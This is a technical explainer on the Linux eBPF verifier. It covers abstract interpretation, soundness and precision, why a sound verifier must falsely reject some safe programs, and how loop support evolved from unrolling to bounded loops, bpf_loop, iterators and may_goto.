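# What conservative code verifiers keep out: loops, complexity limits and false rejections in eBPF

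## What eBPF is and what its verifier checks

eBPF is a facility of the Linux kernel that lets users load small programs into the running kernel and attach them to chosen events, such as the arrival of a network packet. The letters come from "extended Berkeley Packet Filter", though eBPF now does much more than filter packets. Before a program may run, a checker inside the kernel, the verifier, examines its instructions and accepts or rejects it. Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues, in *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier*, put the number of devices running this checker in the billions. It is conservative by design: when it cannot establish that a program is safe, it rejects the program, and some of the programs it turns away would never have done any harm. The people who write eBPF programs pay for that caution, because they have to restructure code that was already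 correct.

### Running one's own code inside the kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and shares it among applications. Linux has to suit almost everyone, so a company with thousands of servers often wants something it does not offer, such as discarding hostile packets before they use up processor time. Configuration settings only adjust existing behavior. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) describes the drawbacks of the alternatives. Engineers who change the kernel's source must carry their change forward to each new version and restart every machine, so a rollout across a large fleet takes weeks or months. A bug in such a change, or in a kernel module (compiled code that an administrator adds to the kernel), can crash a production server. Applications can also bypass the kernel and control the network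 card directly, but then other workloads cannot share it.

eBPF, part of Linux since version 3.18 of December 2014, lets engineers add and replace kernel code without a restart. They use it for load balancing, performance tracing and security policies, and more recently for deciding which process runs next.

Programmers usually write eBPF programs in C. The LWN editor daroc (2025) writes in *Is BPF just a worse version of WebAssembly?* that simple Rust programs also compile if they avoid anything the verifier cannot handle. The compiler translates the source into bytecode, instructions for an abstract machine that closely resembles real processors. A loader in user space, where ordinary applications run, passes the bytecode to the kernel through a system call. If the verifier accepts it, the kernel translates it into native machine code, and the loader attaches the result to a hook, a point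 in the kernel where such programs can run. Gbadamosi and colleagues follow an example program from start to finish. It attaches to a hook in the network driver and drops all incoming UDP traffic over IPv4.

The abstract machine has eleven 64-bit registers. According to Maguire's *Notes on BPF (5)*, R1 to R5 carry arguments to functions, R0 holds the result, R6 to R9 keep their values across calls, and R10 points to the stack, a small, fixed-size scratch area. When the program starts, R1 points to a context, a structure that describes the event. Data that must outlast a single run, or reach an application in user space, goes into a map, a shared table or array. For most other services the program calls helper functions, which are ordinary kernel code; the verifier checks the call's arguments but not the helper's code. Network programs also get packet pointers, with `data` pointing to the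 first byte of the packet and `data_end` pointing just past the last byte available for direct reading.

### What counts as safe

An accepted program runs in kernel mode at native speed, without slow runtime checks, so the verifier has to check almost everything in advance. eBPF Docs' *Verifier* presents this as the trade-off behind the whole design, in which getting a program past the verifier is hard but the program then runs fast.

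The verifier checks that every read and write falls inside a region the program may use, and that the program doesn't access memory after freeing it. It also checks pointer types. In a 2023 talk reported by LWN, a Linux news site, BPF maintainer Alexei Starovoitov called BPF the first strictly typed assembly language because it has no plain "pointer to memory", only pointers to particular kinds of thing. A map lookup, for instance, returns a pointer that may be null, and the program must check that it isn't null before using it. A program may read a stack slot only after writing to it, since leftover contents could disclose kernel data.

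A program that takes a lock or a reference to a kernel object must release it on every path to the exit. It may hold only one lock at a time, which prevents deadlock between two programs that each wait for the other's lock. Every program must also terminate, and the verifier enforces this partly by limiting how many instructions it will examine. Gbadamosi and colleagues also list rules against leaking kernel addresses to user space, accessing kernel data without synchronization, and breaking assumptions that the kernel code around a particular hook depends on.

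The verifier does not check what a program is for. The UDP-dropping example is safe by the verifier's standards, even though it would cut a server off from most name lookups. *KRAKENGUARD*, a design for finer control over eBPF, starts from the problem that a process with the right to load programs can use verified ones to trace sensitive activity or disrupt the system.

### Who may load a program, and why the kernel does the checking

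In practice, users need privileges to load eBPF programs. Linux splits the administrator's powers into separate rights called capabilities. Loading once required CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which grants far more than eBPF needs. Since Linux 5.8, according to eBPF Docs' *BPF Token*, a process can instead combine the narrower CAP_BPF with CAP_NET_ADMIN for networking programs or CAP_PERFMON for tracing programs. Linux 6.9 added a token that lets a privileged process delegate some of these powers to an unprivileged one, such as one in a container.

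A process with no capabilities can load very little. One example is a filter on its own network socket (Sisto, 2025), and many systems forbid even that. Ubuntu turned unprivileged access off by default. Launchpad's *Disable unprivileged BPF by default*, the bug report behind the change, cites the many security problems found over the years despite the verifier. A post on the Openwall security list (2025) advised other distributions to keep unprivileged access off too.

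The verifier checks code even from people who already hold such rights, because an administrator's mistake can crash a kernel just as an attacker's exploit can. The advantage of eBPF over a kernel module is that the verifier looks for such mistakes before the program runs. CAP_BPF is also meant to grant less than control of the whole machine, and a program that could write anywhere in kernel memory would remove that limit.

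The check could in principle happen elsewhere, for instance in a compiler that signs its output, but the kernel would then have to trust that compiler and whoever holds the signing key. This is daroc's reason for wanting verification in the kernel. The system call accepts any sequence of bytes, including one assembled by hand to look like a compiler's work, so the verifier examines the bytecode itself, regardless of where it came from. This also lets one verifier serve every source language. But the verifier then becomes part of the trusted base, the code that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. It also has to be quick, because it runs on production machines and a program can't load until it finishes.

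### A scan, then a simulated run

The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes a check with two stages. The first stage treats the program as a graph, with instructions as nodes and possible jumps as edges, and walks it without tracking register values. It finds unreachable instructions and jumps outside the program. In older kernels this stage also rejected every loop, but current kernels let some through to the second stage.

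That second stage simulates the program from its first instruction. The verifier has no packet to read, so for each register and stack slot it keeps an abstract state, which records the type of the contents and the values they may take. Each instruction changes this state by a fixed rule. For example, copying the context pointer from R1 to R2 makes R2 a context pointer too. Adding two pointers produces a plain number, which the program can no longer use as an address. After a call to a helper function, R1 to R5 become unreadable.

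At a conditional jump, the verifier first tries to determine which branch the program must take. If both are possible, it follows one, queues the other for later, and refines the state on each. For example, if a register may hold anything from 10 to 30, the test "greater than 20" narrows the range to 21 to 30 on one branch and 10 to 20 on the other. The verifier rejects the whole program if a single check fails on any path. Because the number of paths can grow very quickly, it also uses state pruning, which means it stops following a path when it reaches an instruction with a state that an earlier, already accepted state covers.

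Reading from a packet shows how these pieces fit together. Bytes 12 and 13 of an Ethernet frame identify the protocol inside it, and a program that wants them might contain this:

```c
if (data + 14 > data_end)
        return XDP_PASS;
type = *(__u16 *)(data + 12);
```

In the documentation's bytecode version, R3 holds `data` and R4 holds `data_end`. The program copies R3 to R5, adds 14 to R5, and jumps away if R5 exceeds R4. For each packet pointer, the verifier records a constant offset, `off`, and a range, `r`. The range is the number of bytes, counted from the pointer's starting place, that a comparison has shown to exist. A read passes only if its offset plus its size is no more than `r`.

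| Point in the program | Abstract state of R3 | Two-byte read at offset 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the comparison | packet pointer, off = 0, r = 0 | 12 + 2 > 0, rejected |
| After it, packet long enough | packet pointer, off = 0, r = 14 | 12 + 2 ≤ 14, accepted |
| After it, packet too short | packet pointer, off = 0, r = 0 | 12 + 2 > 0, rejected |

Without the `if`, the verifier rejects the program and reports an invalid access to the packet. Real Ethernet frames are always longer than 14 bytes, but nothing in the bytecode establishes that. With the `if`, the verifier accepts the same read. The program compared R5, but R3 gains the range too because the verifier tracks that both pointers started from the same place. R5 has an offset of 14 and a range of 14, which leaves no bytes to read from there. Maguire warns that some helper functions move or resize the packet, and that after calling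 one the program must fetch both pointers again and repeat the comparison.

### Two descriptions of a number

The verifier must track numbers as carefully as pointers, because programs add numbers to pointers and pass them as sizes. For each number, it stores the smallest and largest possible values as an interval, which suits comparisons and addition. It also records whether each bit is 0, 1 or unknown. This record, which kernel developers call a tristate number or tnum, suits the masking that programs constantly do to extract fields from packet headers.

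The verifier can use a register's known bits to narrow its interval, and vice versa. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a register with the interval [2, 6] and the known bits 01x0, where x is unknown. The bits allow only 4 (0100) and 6 (0110), so the verifier can narrow the interval to [4, 6].

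The same 32 bits can mean −1 or 4,294,967,295, depending on whether the program reads them as signed or unsigned, so the verifier has traditionally kept four intervals per register, one signed and one unsigned at both 32 and 64 bits. A kernel patch by Zingerman (2026) introduces a single range for both readings. It arranges the numbers in a circle and treats a range as an arc, so a range can contain just −1 and 0, which are adjacent on the circle. An unsigned interval that includes both has to cover every possible value.

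### Soundness, precision and false rejection

A verifier is sound if every program it accepts is safe. For the simulated run, this requires each step to account for everything that could really happen. Shachnai and colleagues state the condition for a single operation. Let f be the real operation, g the verifier's version of it, and γ(a) the set of actual values that an abstract value a stands for. Then g is sound when

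f(γ(a₁), γ(a₂)) ⊆ γ(g(a₁, a₂)).

The verifier's answer must include every result that the real operation can produce, and it may include others. Adding 10 to a register with the interval [2, 6] gives [12, 16], which is exact. If an addition might overflow 64 bits, the verifier records the full range of 64-bit numbers instead, which is sound but gives almost no information about the result.

Precision is how much of the safe code a sound verifier accepts. Rejecting a safe program is called a false rejection. Neither soundness nor precision is much use alone, because a verifier could be sound by rejecting every program or avoid false rejections by accepting every program.

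Even a simple program can be falsely rejected. Suppose a register's known bits are 1x0x, so it holds 8, 9, 12 or 13, and the program continues only if the value is at least 10. The value must then be 12 or 13. Vishwanathan and colleagues show with these same bits that the verifier settles on the interval [10, 13], because it passes only coarse information between its record of the known bits and its record of the range. If the program then subtracts 12 and uses the result as an index into a two-byte buffer, the index is always 0 or 1, but the verifier computes a lower bound of −2 and rejects the program. Failures of this general kind also occur in production. Vishwanathan and colleagues cite an outage in which valid programs from Cilium, a networking system for container clusters, failed verification after a machine rebooted, and the whole cluster lost connectivity.

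Soundness and precision can also fail together. The Linux kernel commit log (2026) for October 1 describes a bug involving two packet pointers, the second always 8 bytes beyond the first. The verifier had recorded a maximum offset of 50 for the first pointer. It should have recorded 58 for the second, but it recorded 56 because the known bits showed that this was the real maximum. Both were valid upper bounds, but they differed by 6 while the pointers differed by 8. If the program compared the second pointer with the end of the packet, the verifier treated 56 bytes as readable and rejected a valid 8-byte read through the first, because 50 + 8 is 58. If the program compared the first pointer, the verifier treated 50 bytes as readable and accepted a read one byte past what the comparison had covered, because 56 − 7 + 1 is 50. Starovoitov's fix restores soundness at the expense of some precision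 by no longer using known bits to tighten the 64-bit bounds of such pointers.

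## Why a sound verifier rejects some safe programs, and what kinds of cost follow

Kernel developers have removed false rejections one by one for years. A theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936 implies that no sound verifier can avoid them all for programs in general. A perfect check is possible in principle for eBPF programs, because they have a fixed amount of memory and must stop, but it would take too long.

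### The argument from the halting problem

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose a checker H always decided this correctly. A programmer could then write a program D that reads the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. D loops forever if H returns "halts" and stops if H returns "runs forever". When D is run on its own text, either answer from H about D is wrong, so H cannot exist.

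A perfect safety checker cannot exist, because it could be used to solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. To find out whether a program P halts on an input x, one could give the checker a program Q that ignores its own input and runs P on x. Q terminates on every input exactly when P halts on x. A similar construction works for memory safety. Q simulates P on x inside memory that Q may use, then reads a forbidden address if the simulation ends, so it makes the forbidden read exactly when P halts on x. More generally, by Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide a property of the function a program computes, unless all programs have that property or none do. A forbidden read concerns how a program runs, not which function it computes, so Rice's theorem does not directly cover memory safety and the construction with Q is still needed.

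Sun and Su list soundness, completeness and decidability as the goals for a verifier in *Lazy Abstraction Refinement with Proof*. A sound verifier never accepts an unsafe program, a complete one accepts every safe program, and a decidable one always reaches an answer. No verifier for a general programming language can have all three properties. A kernel cannot accept unsafe code or wait forever for an answer, so its verifier must give up completeness. The eBPF verifier in DPDK, a toolkit for fast networking outside the kernel, has the same priorities. It may reject unusual valid programs but must never accept dangerous ones, according to *AI Assisted Formal Verification of the DPDK eBPF Verifier* (2026).

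The Linux verifier cannot run forever, because it counts the instructions it processes and rejects the program once the count passes one million. In LWN's *Comments on "Bounded loops in BPF for the 5.3 kernel"* (2019), one reader asked whether it could, since the verifier is a C program like any other, and another reader, johill, pointed to the line of code that enforces the limit.

In a general language, a sound checker that always gives an answer must falsely reject infinitely many programs. If there were only finitely many, its developers could list them as exceptions and have a perfect checker, which the theorem rules out. But no particular safe program has to be rejected, because developers can always extend a checker to accept one more. *Evolution of Value Tracking in the BPF Verifier* (Yu, 2026) describes a program that reads a length from a map, continues only if it is between 1 and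 8, and passes it to a helper function that fills an 8-byte buffer. The verifier in Linux 3.18 could not accept this program because it tracked only constants. Linux 4.9 added range tracking, and 4.11 added variable lengths for helpers. More recently, Vishwanathan and colleagues wrote five safe programs with unsafe instructions on a branch that can never execute. The standard verifier rejects all five. Their modified verifier accepts them and gives the same verdicts as the standard one on 5,563 existing test configurations.

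### With fixed memory, the obstacle is cost

The impossibility proof needs unlimited memory, because Q must be able to run any program P. An eBPF program has a fixed amount of memory. If its number of steps is also limited, we can in principle decide whether it is safe by running it on every possible input, up to the step limit, and checking whether it breaks a rule.

The trouble is the number of inputs. A packet of 1,500 bytes, the usual maximum on Ethernet, can take

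256¹⁵⁰⁰ = 2¹²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2.3 × 10³⁶¹²

different values. A machine that tested a billion billion packets per second would need roughly 10³⁵⁸⁷ years. The packet is also only part of the input, since the program may read maps and call helper functions whose results vary.

Many safety questions depend on so few bits that they could be settled even by the crudest method, trying every input. Sun and Su give an example in which a register r0 holds a number from 0 to 15. The program takes a pointer to the start of a 16-byte buffer, adds r0, adds 15 − r0, and reads one byte, which is always the last byte of the buffer. The verifier does not try the 16 possible values of r0. It tracks r0 and 15 − r0 as separate ranges from 0 to 15, computes a total of up to 30, and rejects the program.

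A program called a solver can settle such questions exactly by treating the safety condition as a logical formula. Sun and Su point out that this reduces to Boolean satisfiability, which is decidable but NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every instance of it in polynomial time. Solvers handle most of these formulas quickly in practice, but a kernel that needs a prompt answer about every program can't rely on that. Sun and Su would therefore run the solver in user space and have the kernel check only the resulting proof.

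In *The complexity of loop programs* (1967), Albert Meyer and Dennis Ritchie warned against drawing practical conclusions too quickly from the theory of computation. They pointed out that a problem that is solvable in theory may be impractical to solve, and that an undecidable problem may still be manageable in the cases people care about. Both warnings apply to eBPF. Undecidability doesn't explain why the verifier rejects the 16-case program, and a perfect verifier could still take too much computation to be practical even where safety is decidable.

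### Three kinds of cost

The verifier's restrictions can rule out a computation entirely, force a programmer to write it differently, or make the accepted version larger, slower or more work to write. These are separate losses, but people often conflate them when arguing about eBPF.

Conway's Game of Life gives an example of a computation that eBPF rules out. In the game, a simple rule updates a grid of live and dead cells in rounds. Suppose a program receives a packet and then updates the grid until an earlier pattern recurs. A fixed grid has finitely many patterns, so the program always terminates and could in principle be safe. But the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of cells, and the kernel limits how long any single run can last. On a large enough grid, no accepted program can follow every starting pattern until a pattern recurs. Few users would miss such a program,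 because it could take far too long to process a packet.

Sun and Su also show a more ordinary safe program that the verifier rejects. It records two call stacks, one from an application and one from the kernel, in a single buffer of L bytes. A helper function writes the first stack and returns its length, u. The program then calls the helper again to write the second stack at offset u, with a limit of L − u bytes. The second write always fits because it ends at byte u + (L − u) = L at the latest. But the verifier again tracks the offset and the size separately. Each may be as large as L, so the verifier calculates that the write could end at byte 2L. Doubling the buffer makes the verifier accept the program without other changes to the code.

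The accepted program still does the computation in that case, but it reserves twice the memory it needs on every processor. Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, describe developers splitting large programs into pieces to satisfy the verifier's limits, which adds overhead at run time. Developers also have to find a version the verifier will accept, work that *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) attributes to the language-verifier gap, the mismatch between what a programming language allows and what the verifier accepts after compilation.

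A very small change can also be enough to get a program accepted. In *BPF verifier complexity limit*, viveksb007 (2026) compiled one source file in two ways. With a subroutine copied into each place that used it, the program had 38 instructions, and the verifier rejected it after processing 1,000,001. Keeping the subroutine as a separate function increased the program to 43 instructions, but the verifier accepted it after processing 6,742.

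When the verifier rejects a program, another program may still compute the same result. A test program that Starovoitov added to the kernel's *selftests/bpf* in 2019 loops 2³² times and adds a saved register value to a total on each pass. The test passes only if the verifier rejects the program. The function returns only the lowest 32 bits of the total, which are always zero after the same number is added 2³² times. So as long as the saved value stays the same during the run, a program that immediately returns 0 gives the same result.

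### How much longer an always-halting program can be

Meyer and Ritchie studied a small language in which every program halts. Its registers hold non-negative integers of any size. Three of its five instructions copy a register, add 1 to it or set it to zero. The other two, LOOP X and END, enclose a block that runs as many times as the number X held on entry, even if the block changes X. This program therefore doubles X instead of running forever:

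```
LOOP X
    X = X + 1
END
```

LOOP programs compute exactly the primitive recursive functions, which include multiplication, exponentiation and finding the x-th prime number. A program's length and the depth of its nested loops together give an upper bound on its running time. The bound comes from repeated doubling for one level of loops, from 2ˣ for two levels, and from a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below, for three. Meyer and Ritchie remark that a program that needs all the time the seven-level bound allows might as well contain an infinite loop, because on any input above two it would outlast the Milky Way.

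The same thing can happen in eBPF. Jia and colleagues nested calls to `bpf_loop`, a helper that repeats a function, in a program that the verifier accepted. They ran it for 800 seconds and calculated that more nesting and chaining could extend the run to millions of years. Programs that are guaranteed to halt can also be hard to analyze. Meyer and Ritchie proved that for LOOP programs with three or more levels, no algorithm can always tell whether a program runs much faster than expected from its nesting.

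Languages in which every program halts can also require longer programs. *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014) uses the greatest common divisor of two numbers as an example. The simplest method subtracts the smaller number from the larger until one of them reaches zero. This always ends because their sum keeps falling. A general language can express the method in a few lines and leave the proof of termination to the programmer. If the only loop counts down by ones, the program must also contain a counter large enough to cover every step, which adds code and slows the program.

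Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that this penalty has no upper limit. Let G be a general language and L a language in which every program halts. Write s_G(f) and s_L(f) for the lengths of the shortest programs that compute a function f in each. For any computable growth function b, however steep, there is an f that both languages can compute and for which

s_L(f) > b(s_G(f)).

One proof uses a program in G that first computes its own length s, which a standard technique allows. It then lists all L programs of length at most b(s), numbering them from 0 to k − 1. Given an input i below k, it runs program i on i and returns the result plus 1. Given any other input, it returns 0. This program always halts, because every L program does. It disagrees with each listed program i on input i, so no L program of length b(s) or less computes the same function. A longer L program does, because the function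 is zero on all but finitely many inputs and L can store the exceptions in a table.

Blum's theorem doesn't predict how much longer eBPF programs will be. It guarantees a bad case for each growth function, but the proof's example is a function nobody would want to compute. The theorem also concerns programs of unlimited length, whereas Linux can accept only finitely many programs, and the severe cases may all lie beyond its limits. When a program would have to exceed those limits, the penalty is rejection rather than extra length.

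Developers have seen much milder growth in practice. Before the verifier accepted loops, compilers had to unroll them, writing out the body once for each iteration. One kernel test uses a loop to read up to 600 levels of a Python program's call stack. Its compiled code contains five copies of that loop, each with about 110 instructions.

| Form of the test program | Approximate length in instructions |
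|---|---|
| Loops left intact | 1,500 |
| Each loop body written out about 150 times | 82,000 |
| Each loop body written out 600 times | 298,000 |

Starovoitov gives the first two figures. Facebook (2019) gives the third in a comment in the test's source code, and warns that some jumps might then be too long for the 16-bit field that stores their distance. A 200-fold increase is serious, but the length grows only in proportion to the number of iterations. With nested loops, it grows with the product of the loops' iteration counts.

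Some of eBPF's extra code length comes from causes other than the verifier. In *Quantifying the Code-Size Overhead of eBPF JIT Compilation*, Duong, Sun and Su compiled Cilium's networking code both for eBPF and directly for an x86 processor. Comparing a single byte took three instructions through eBPF and one directly, and copying an IPv6 address took more than 40 instead of four. They attribute the gap to the bytecode's small instruction set and to optimizations missing from the compiler, though they add that the verifier might hinder some of those optimizations.

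### Is eBPF Turing complete?

A language is Turing complete if it can express any computation a general-purpose computer could perform given enough time and memory. According to Trail of Bits' *Harnessing the eBPF Verifier* (2023), eBPF is deliberately not Turing complete. Isovalent, a company that develops Cilium, maintains that eBPF is Turing complete and showed the Game of Life running in it at KubeCon in Paris. With a suitable starting pattern, the Game of Life can imitate any computer, so a system that can run it without limit is Turing complete.

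Every eBPF run must end, so Isovalent's engineers chained runs together to keep the Game of Life going. They considered tail calls, in which one program hands over to another and does not get control back. By their count, Linux allows up to 31 in a row, which raises the total verification budget from one million instructions to 31 million. This allows larger programs, but the chain still ends. Timers, which Linux added in version 5.15, let the game continue without limit. A network packet starts the first round. The program calculates the new grid, saves it in a map and sets a timer for two seconds. When the timer expires, the kernel calls a function that calculates the next round and sets the timer again. In the source code, Isovalent's *eBPF Game of Life*, the timer is stored in a map, where it outlasts the run that set it.

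The Game of Life is Turing complete only on an unlimited grid, and a map has a fixed size, but the same objection applies to any real computer running C. excors, a reader in the 2019 LWN discussion, argued that the bytecode language may be Turing complete but that the programs the verifier accepts cannot be, provided it accepts only those it can prove will halt. This is still true of each round in Isovalent's demonstration, even though the series of rounds can be endless. The verifier checks the timer's function under the usual rules, and the function has to return before the kernel can start the next round.

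The gap between runs doesn't matter for some jobs, such as a background calculation that can save its progress in a map and continue later. The verifier treats values read back from a map as unknown, however, so the program may have to check them again. But a packet filter must return its verdict before its run ends. If it sets a timer to finish a longer calculation, the answer comes after the kernel has already passed or dropped the packet. Isovalent itself still uses Envoy, a conventional proxy program, for much of Cilium's application-level networking.

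## The termination requirement: from no loops to loops stopped at run time

The kernel has to wait while a packet filter runs, so the verifier accepts a program only if every run is guaranteed to end. Until 2019, the verifier ensured this by banning loops. It then began to accept loops that it could follow to their exit. Later additions to Linux let the kernel count a loop's iterations, or check the clock, while the program runs.

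| Form of loop | First Linux version | Why it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Unrolled loop | 3.18 | The compiled program contains no loop |
| Bounded loop | 5.3 | The verifier has followed it to its exit |
| `bpf_for_each_map_elem` | 5.13 | A map has a limited number of elements |
| `bpf_loop` | 5.17 | The helper stops after at most 8,388,608 iterations |
| Open-coded iterator | 6.4 | The kernel's iterator runs out of elements |
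| `may_goto` | 6.9 | A hidden counter or clock runs out |

### No loops at all

Before Linux 5.3, the verifier's first scan rejected any jump back to an instruction that the current path had already passed. Without such a jump, no instruction in a function can run twice during one call, so a function of n instructions runs at most n instructions per call, not counting those in the functions it calls. The verifier can establish this limit without using any register's value.

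Programmers who needed a loop asked the compiler to unroll it:

```c
#pragma unroll
for (int i = 0; i < 10; i++) {
        /* do something */
}
```

The unrolled program contains only forward jumps. As eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF* points out, unrolling works only if the compiler knows the number of iterations. A programmer could handle data of varying length by unrolling the loop to a maximum number of iterations and adding an early exit, but the program would then ignore any data past that limit.

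### Following a loop to its exit

The *state pruning timeline* (2026), a dated list of changes to the verifier, records support for bounded loops under Linux 5.3. Suppose a loop starts with `i = 0` and continues while `i < 100`. The verifier tracks the exact value of `i`, so it determines that the test succeeds at 0 and simulates the body. It repeats this for each value of `i` until `i` reaches 100 and the test fails. It needs no separate proof of termination because the simulation has reached the end of the loop.

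However, every iteration counts towards the verifier's instruction budget. eBPF Docs estimates that a loop of 100 iterations, with 20 instructions and a few branches in its body, uses a few thousand instructions of that budget.

A common mistake is to take the number of iterations straight from the data. The length field of an IPv4 packet has 16 bits, so the verifier has to allow for up to 65,535 iterations of a loop over the packet's bytes. With a 20-instruction body, that is 1.3 million instructions, which exceeds the verifier's instruction limit. eBPF Docs suggests copying the length into a variable and capping it at 100. The verifier can then finish, but the program examines only the first 100 bytes of a longer packet. That is enough for many filters, though not for one that has to search the whole packet.

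Some loops have no counter that the verifier can follow. The subtraction method for the greatest common divisor is one:

```c
while (a != b) {
        if (a > b)
                a -= b;
        else
                b -= a;
}
```

The loop always ends if both numbers start above zero, because their sum keeps falling. The verifier tracks a separate range for each number but does not track their sum, so it always finds a possible path around the loop again and falsely rejects the program.

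When an ordinary loop returns to its start in exactly the same abstract state, the verifier reports an infinite loop, because the simulation has made no progress and nothing else shows that the loop ends. A real run might still end, since one abstract state stands for many combinations of actual values.

### Letting a helper do the counting

One way around this is to move the counting into the kernel. The helper `bpf_for_each_map_elem` calls a function from the program once for each element of a map. The more general `bpf_loop` takes a number of iterations, a function to use as the loop body, and a pointer to data that the iterations share. It passes the current index to the function on each call, and the function can end the loop early through its return value. Since the helper stops at its limit, the verifier doesn't have to follow the loop to the end.

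The verifier repeatedly simulates the function that forms the body of such a loop until it reaches a state that an earlier one covers, as Zingerman explains in a kernel commit on `bpf_loop`. Checking the body only once, as people often say the verifier does, would be unsafe if an early iteration could change something that a later one depends on. Suppose the shared data contains a position in a 64-byte buffer, and each call writes 8 bytes there and moves the position forward by 8. The first eight calls are safe, but the ninth writes past the end.

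That commit fixes a soundness bug in this method. To save work, the verifier marks the numbers whose values have mattered for safety and can ignore differences in the others when it compares two states. Some of these marks were missing in loops run by helpers. The verifier could therefore treat two states as equivalent even though they differed in a number that mattered, and it accepted an unsafe program.

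### Iterators, where a repeated state is good news

A separate function is an awkward way to write a loop body. With open-coded iterators, the body stays where a C programmer would expect it:

```c
bpf_iter_num_new(&iter, 0, 3);
while ((n = bpf_iter_num_next(&iter)))
        total += *n;
bpf_iter_num_destroy(&iter);
```

This adds 0, 1 and 2 to `total`. The program creates an iterator, gets numbers from it until it returns null, and then destroys it. The `bpf_for` macro hides these steps. LWN's *Generic iterators for BPF* (2023) called counting this way "not hugely exciting", since `bpf_loop` could already do it, but said more advanced uses were likely to follow, perhaps in process scheduling. Iterators can also step through kernel objects.

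At each call to `bpf_iter_num_next`, the verifier checks two cases. It first assumes that the function returns null and checks the code after the loop. It then assumes that the function returns a number and checks the loop body up to the next call. If the state at that call matches the state at an earlier one, the verifier stops checking the loop and treats it as safe.

When a state repeats, the verifier rejects an ordinary loop but finishes checking an iterator loop. If a later pass starts from a state that an earlier one covers, it can't break any rule that the earlier one couldn't also break. The verifier is already checking the earlier state, so it doesn't need another pass to establish safety. But the repetition doesn't show that the loop will end. For an iterator, the kernel guarantees that the function will eventually return null. An ordinary loop has no such guarantee, so the verifier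 has to find the exit itself.

### A hidden counter

An iterator still requires the programmer to write the loop in a particular way. In a 2024 kernel patch, Starovoitov introduced the `may_goto` instruction, which adds the same kind of termination guarantee to any `for` or `while` loop. Programmers insert it with the `cond_break` or `can_loop` macro.

The verifier treats `may_goto` as a jump out of the loop that might happen at any time, and checks the program both with the jump taken and without it. It also reserves 8 bytes of the program's stack for a counter and replaces `may_goto` with a few ordinary instructions that update the counter and leave the loop when the counter reaches zero. The original version allows about 8.4 million iterations, and most loops finish long before then.

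With `can_loop` added to its condition, the greatest-common-divisor program can pass the verifier. But if `a` is 4,294,967,295 and `b` is 1, it needs more than four billion subtractions. The hidden counter ends the loop long before that, with `a` still at about 4.29 billion, and the program continues as if the loop had finished normally. The programmer has to check whether `a` equals `b` before using the result, because the verifier has only established that leaving early is safe. A better algorithm, which divides and keeps the remainder, takes fewer than 50 steps for any two 32-bit numbers, so a bounded loop would be enough.

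Eight million iterations can pass very quickly. The Linux kernel commit that replaced the counter with a clock, written by Kumar Kartikeya Dwivedi in 2025, gives locks as the reason. A program that waits in a loop for another processor to release a lock may need more time than the counter allows. Dwivedi measured an empty loop on an Intel server:

| Loop | Iterations before it stopped | Total time | Time per iteration |
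|---|---|---|---|
| `may_goto` with a counter | 8,388,608 | 3 ms | 0.36 ns |
| `may_goto` with a clock | 589,674,932 | 250 ms | 0.42 ns |
| `bpf_for` | 8,388,608 | 10 ms | 1.19 ns |

The timed version is almost as fast because it rarely reads the clock. It counts down from 65,535 and checks the time only when it reaches zero, about 9,000 times in the 250-millisecond test. The first check records the starting time. At each later check, the kernel restarts the countdown if less than 250 milliseconds have passed. Otherwise, it leaves the count at zero, so the loop ends on its next iteration and any later `may_goto` loop in the same function call stops immediately.

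The clock works only on processors for which the kernel's machine-code generator supports it. On other processors, the limit is still the simple counter. Jiang (2026) posted patches in July to add the timed version for RISC-V.

### One array loop, five ways

Small changes to a loop can affect how the verifier checks it. Suppose `arr` holds 100 numbers in ordinary memory and the loop body is `sum += arr[i]`. The table applies if the compiler keeps each comparison as written. The global variable `zero` contains 0, but the verifier treats its value as unknown.

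| Loop | Range of `i` inside the body | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `for (i = 0; i < 100; i++)` | one exact value per pass | accepted after checking every iteration |
| `for (i = 0; i < 100 && can_loop; i++)` | one exact value per pass | accepted after checking every iteration |
| `for (i = zero; i < 100 && can_loop; i++)`, signed `i` | −2,147,483,648 to 99 | rejected |
| The same loop, unsigned `i` | 0 to 99 | accepted after a few passes |
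| `bpf_for(i, 0, 100)` | 0 to 99 | accepted after a few passes |

The second loop is surprising because `can_loop` should mean the verifier doesn't have to follow it to the end. Starovoitov (2024) explains that the test `i < 100` makes the verifier mark the exact value of `i` as relevant to safety. The states with `i` equal to 0, 1 and 2 then never match, and the verifier falls back to checking the loop as a bounded one.

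Starting from `zero` avoids this. If `i` is an unsigned 32-bit number, the verifier begins with every value from 0 to 4,294,967,295, and the test narrows this to 0 to 99, which are all valid array indexes. After the increment, `i` is between 1 and 100, which the starting range already covers. If `i` is signed, the same test still allows negative numbers, so the verifier rejects the program for a possible read before the start of the array. The real value of `i` is never negative, and declaring it unsigned gets the program accepted. The `bpf_for` macro avoids the problem by comparing each number with both limits.

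This trick hides a known starting value from the verifier, so the programmer speeds up verification by giving the verifier less information. Starovoitov recommended it in the commit that added `may_goto`, and pointed out that such loops work well with arenas, which are large areas of memory that an eBPF program can share with an application. Programs can use arena pointers without proving they are within bounds, so even the signed version of the loop would be fine there.

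### Scalar evolution

Widening replaces a number that changes on each pass with a range that covers many passes. The verifier already does this in iterator and `may_goto` loops, but Zingerman (2025), in *Loops handling by BPF verifier and what should we do about it?*, called the existing widening too crude and listed the lack of bounds for loop counters as another problem. Plain `for` loops did not benefit from widening, and in June 2026, LWN's *BPF loop verification with scalar evolution* reported that the verifier still went through them one iteration at a time.

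Zingerman's solution borrows a technique from compilers called scalar evolution, which looks for a formula that describes how a register changes from one pass to the next. Zingerman (2026), in *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*, presented a prototype to other kernel developers in May. One of its examples is:

```c
i = 0;
while (i < 1000) {
        /* loop body */
        i++;
}
```

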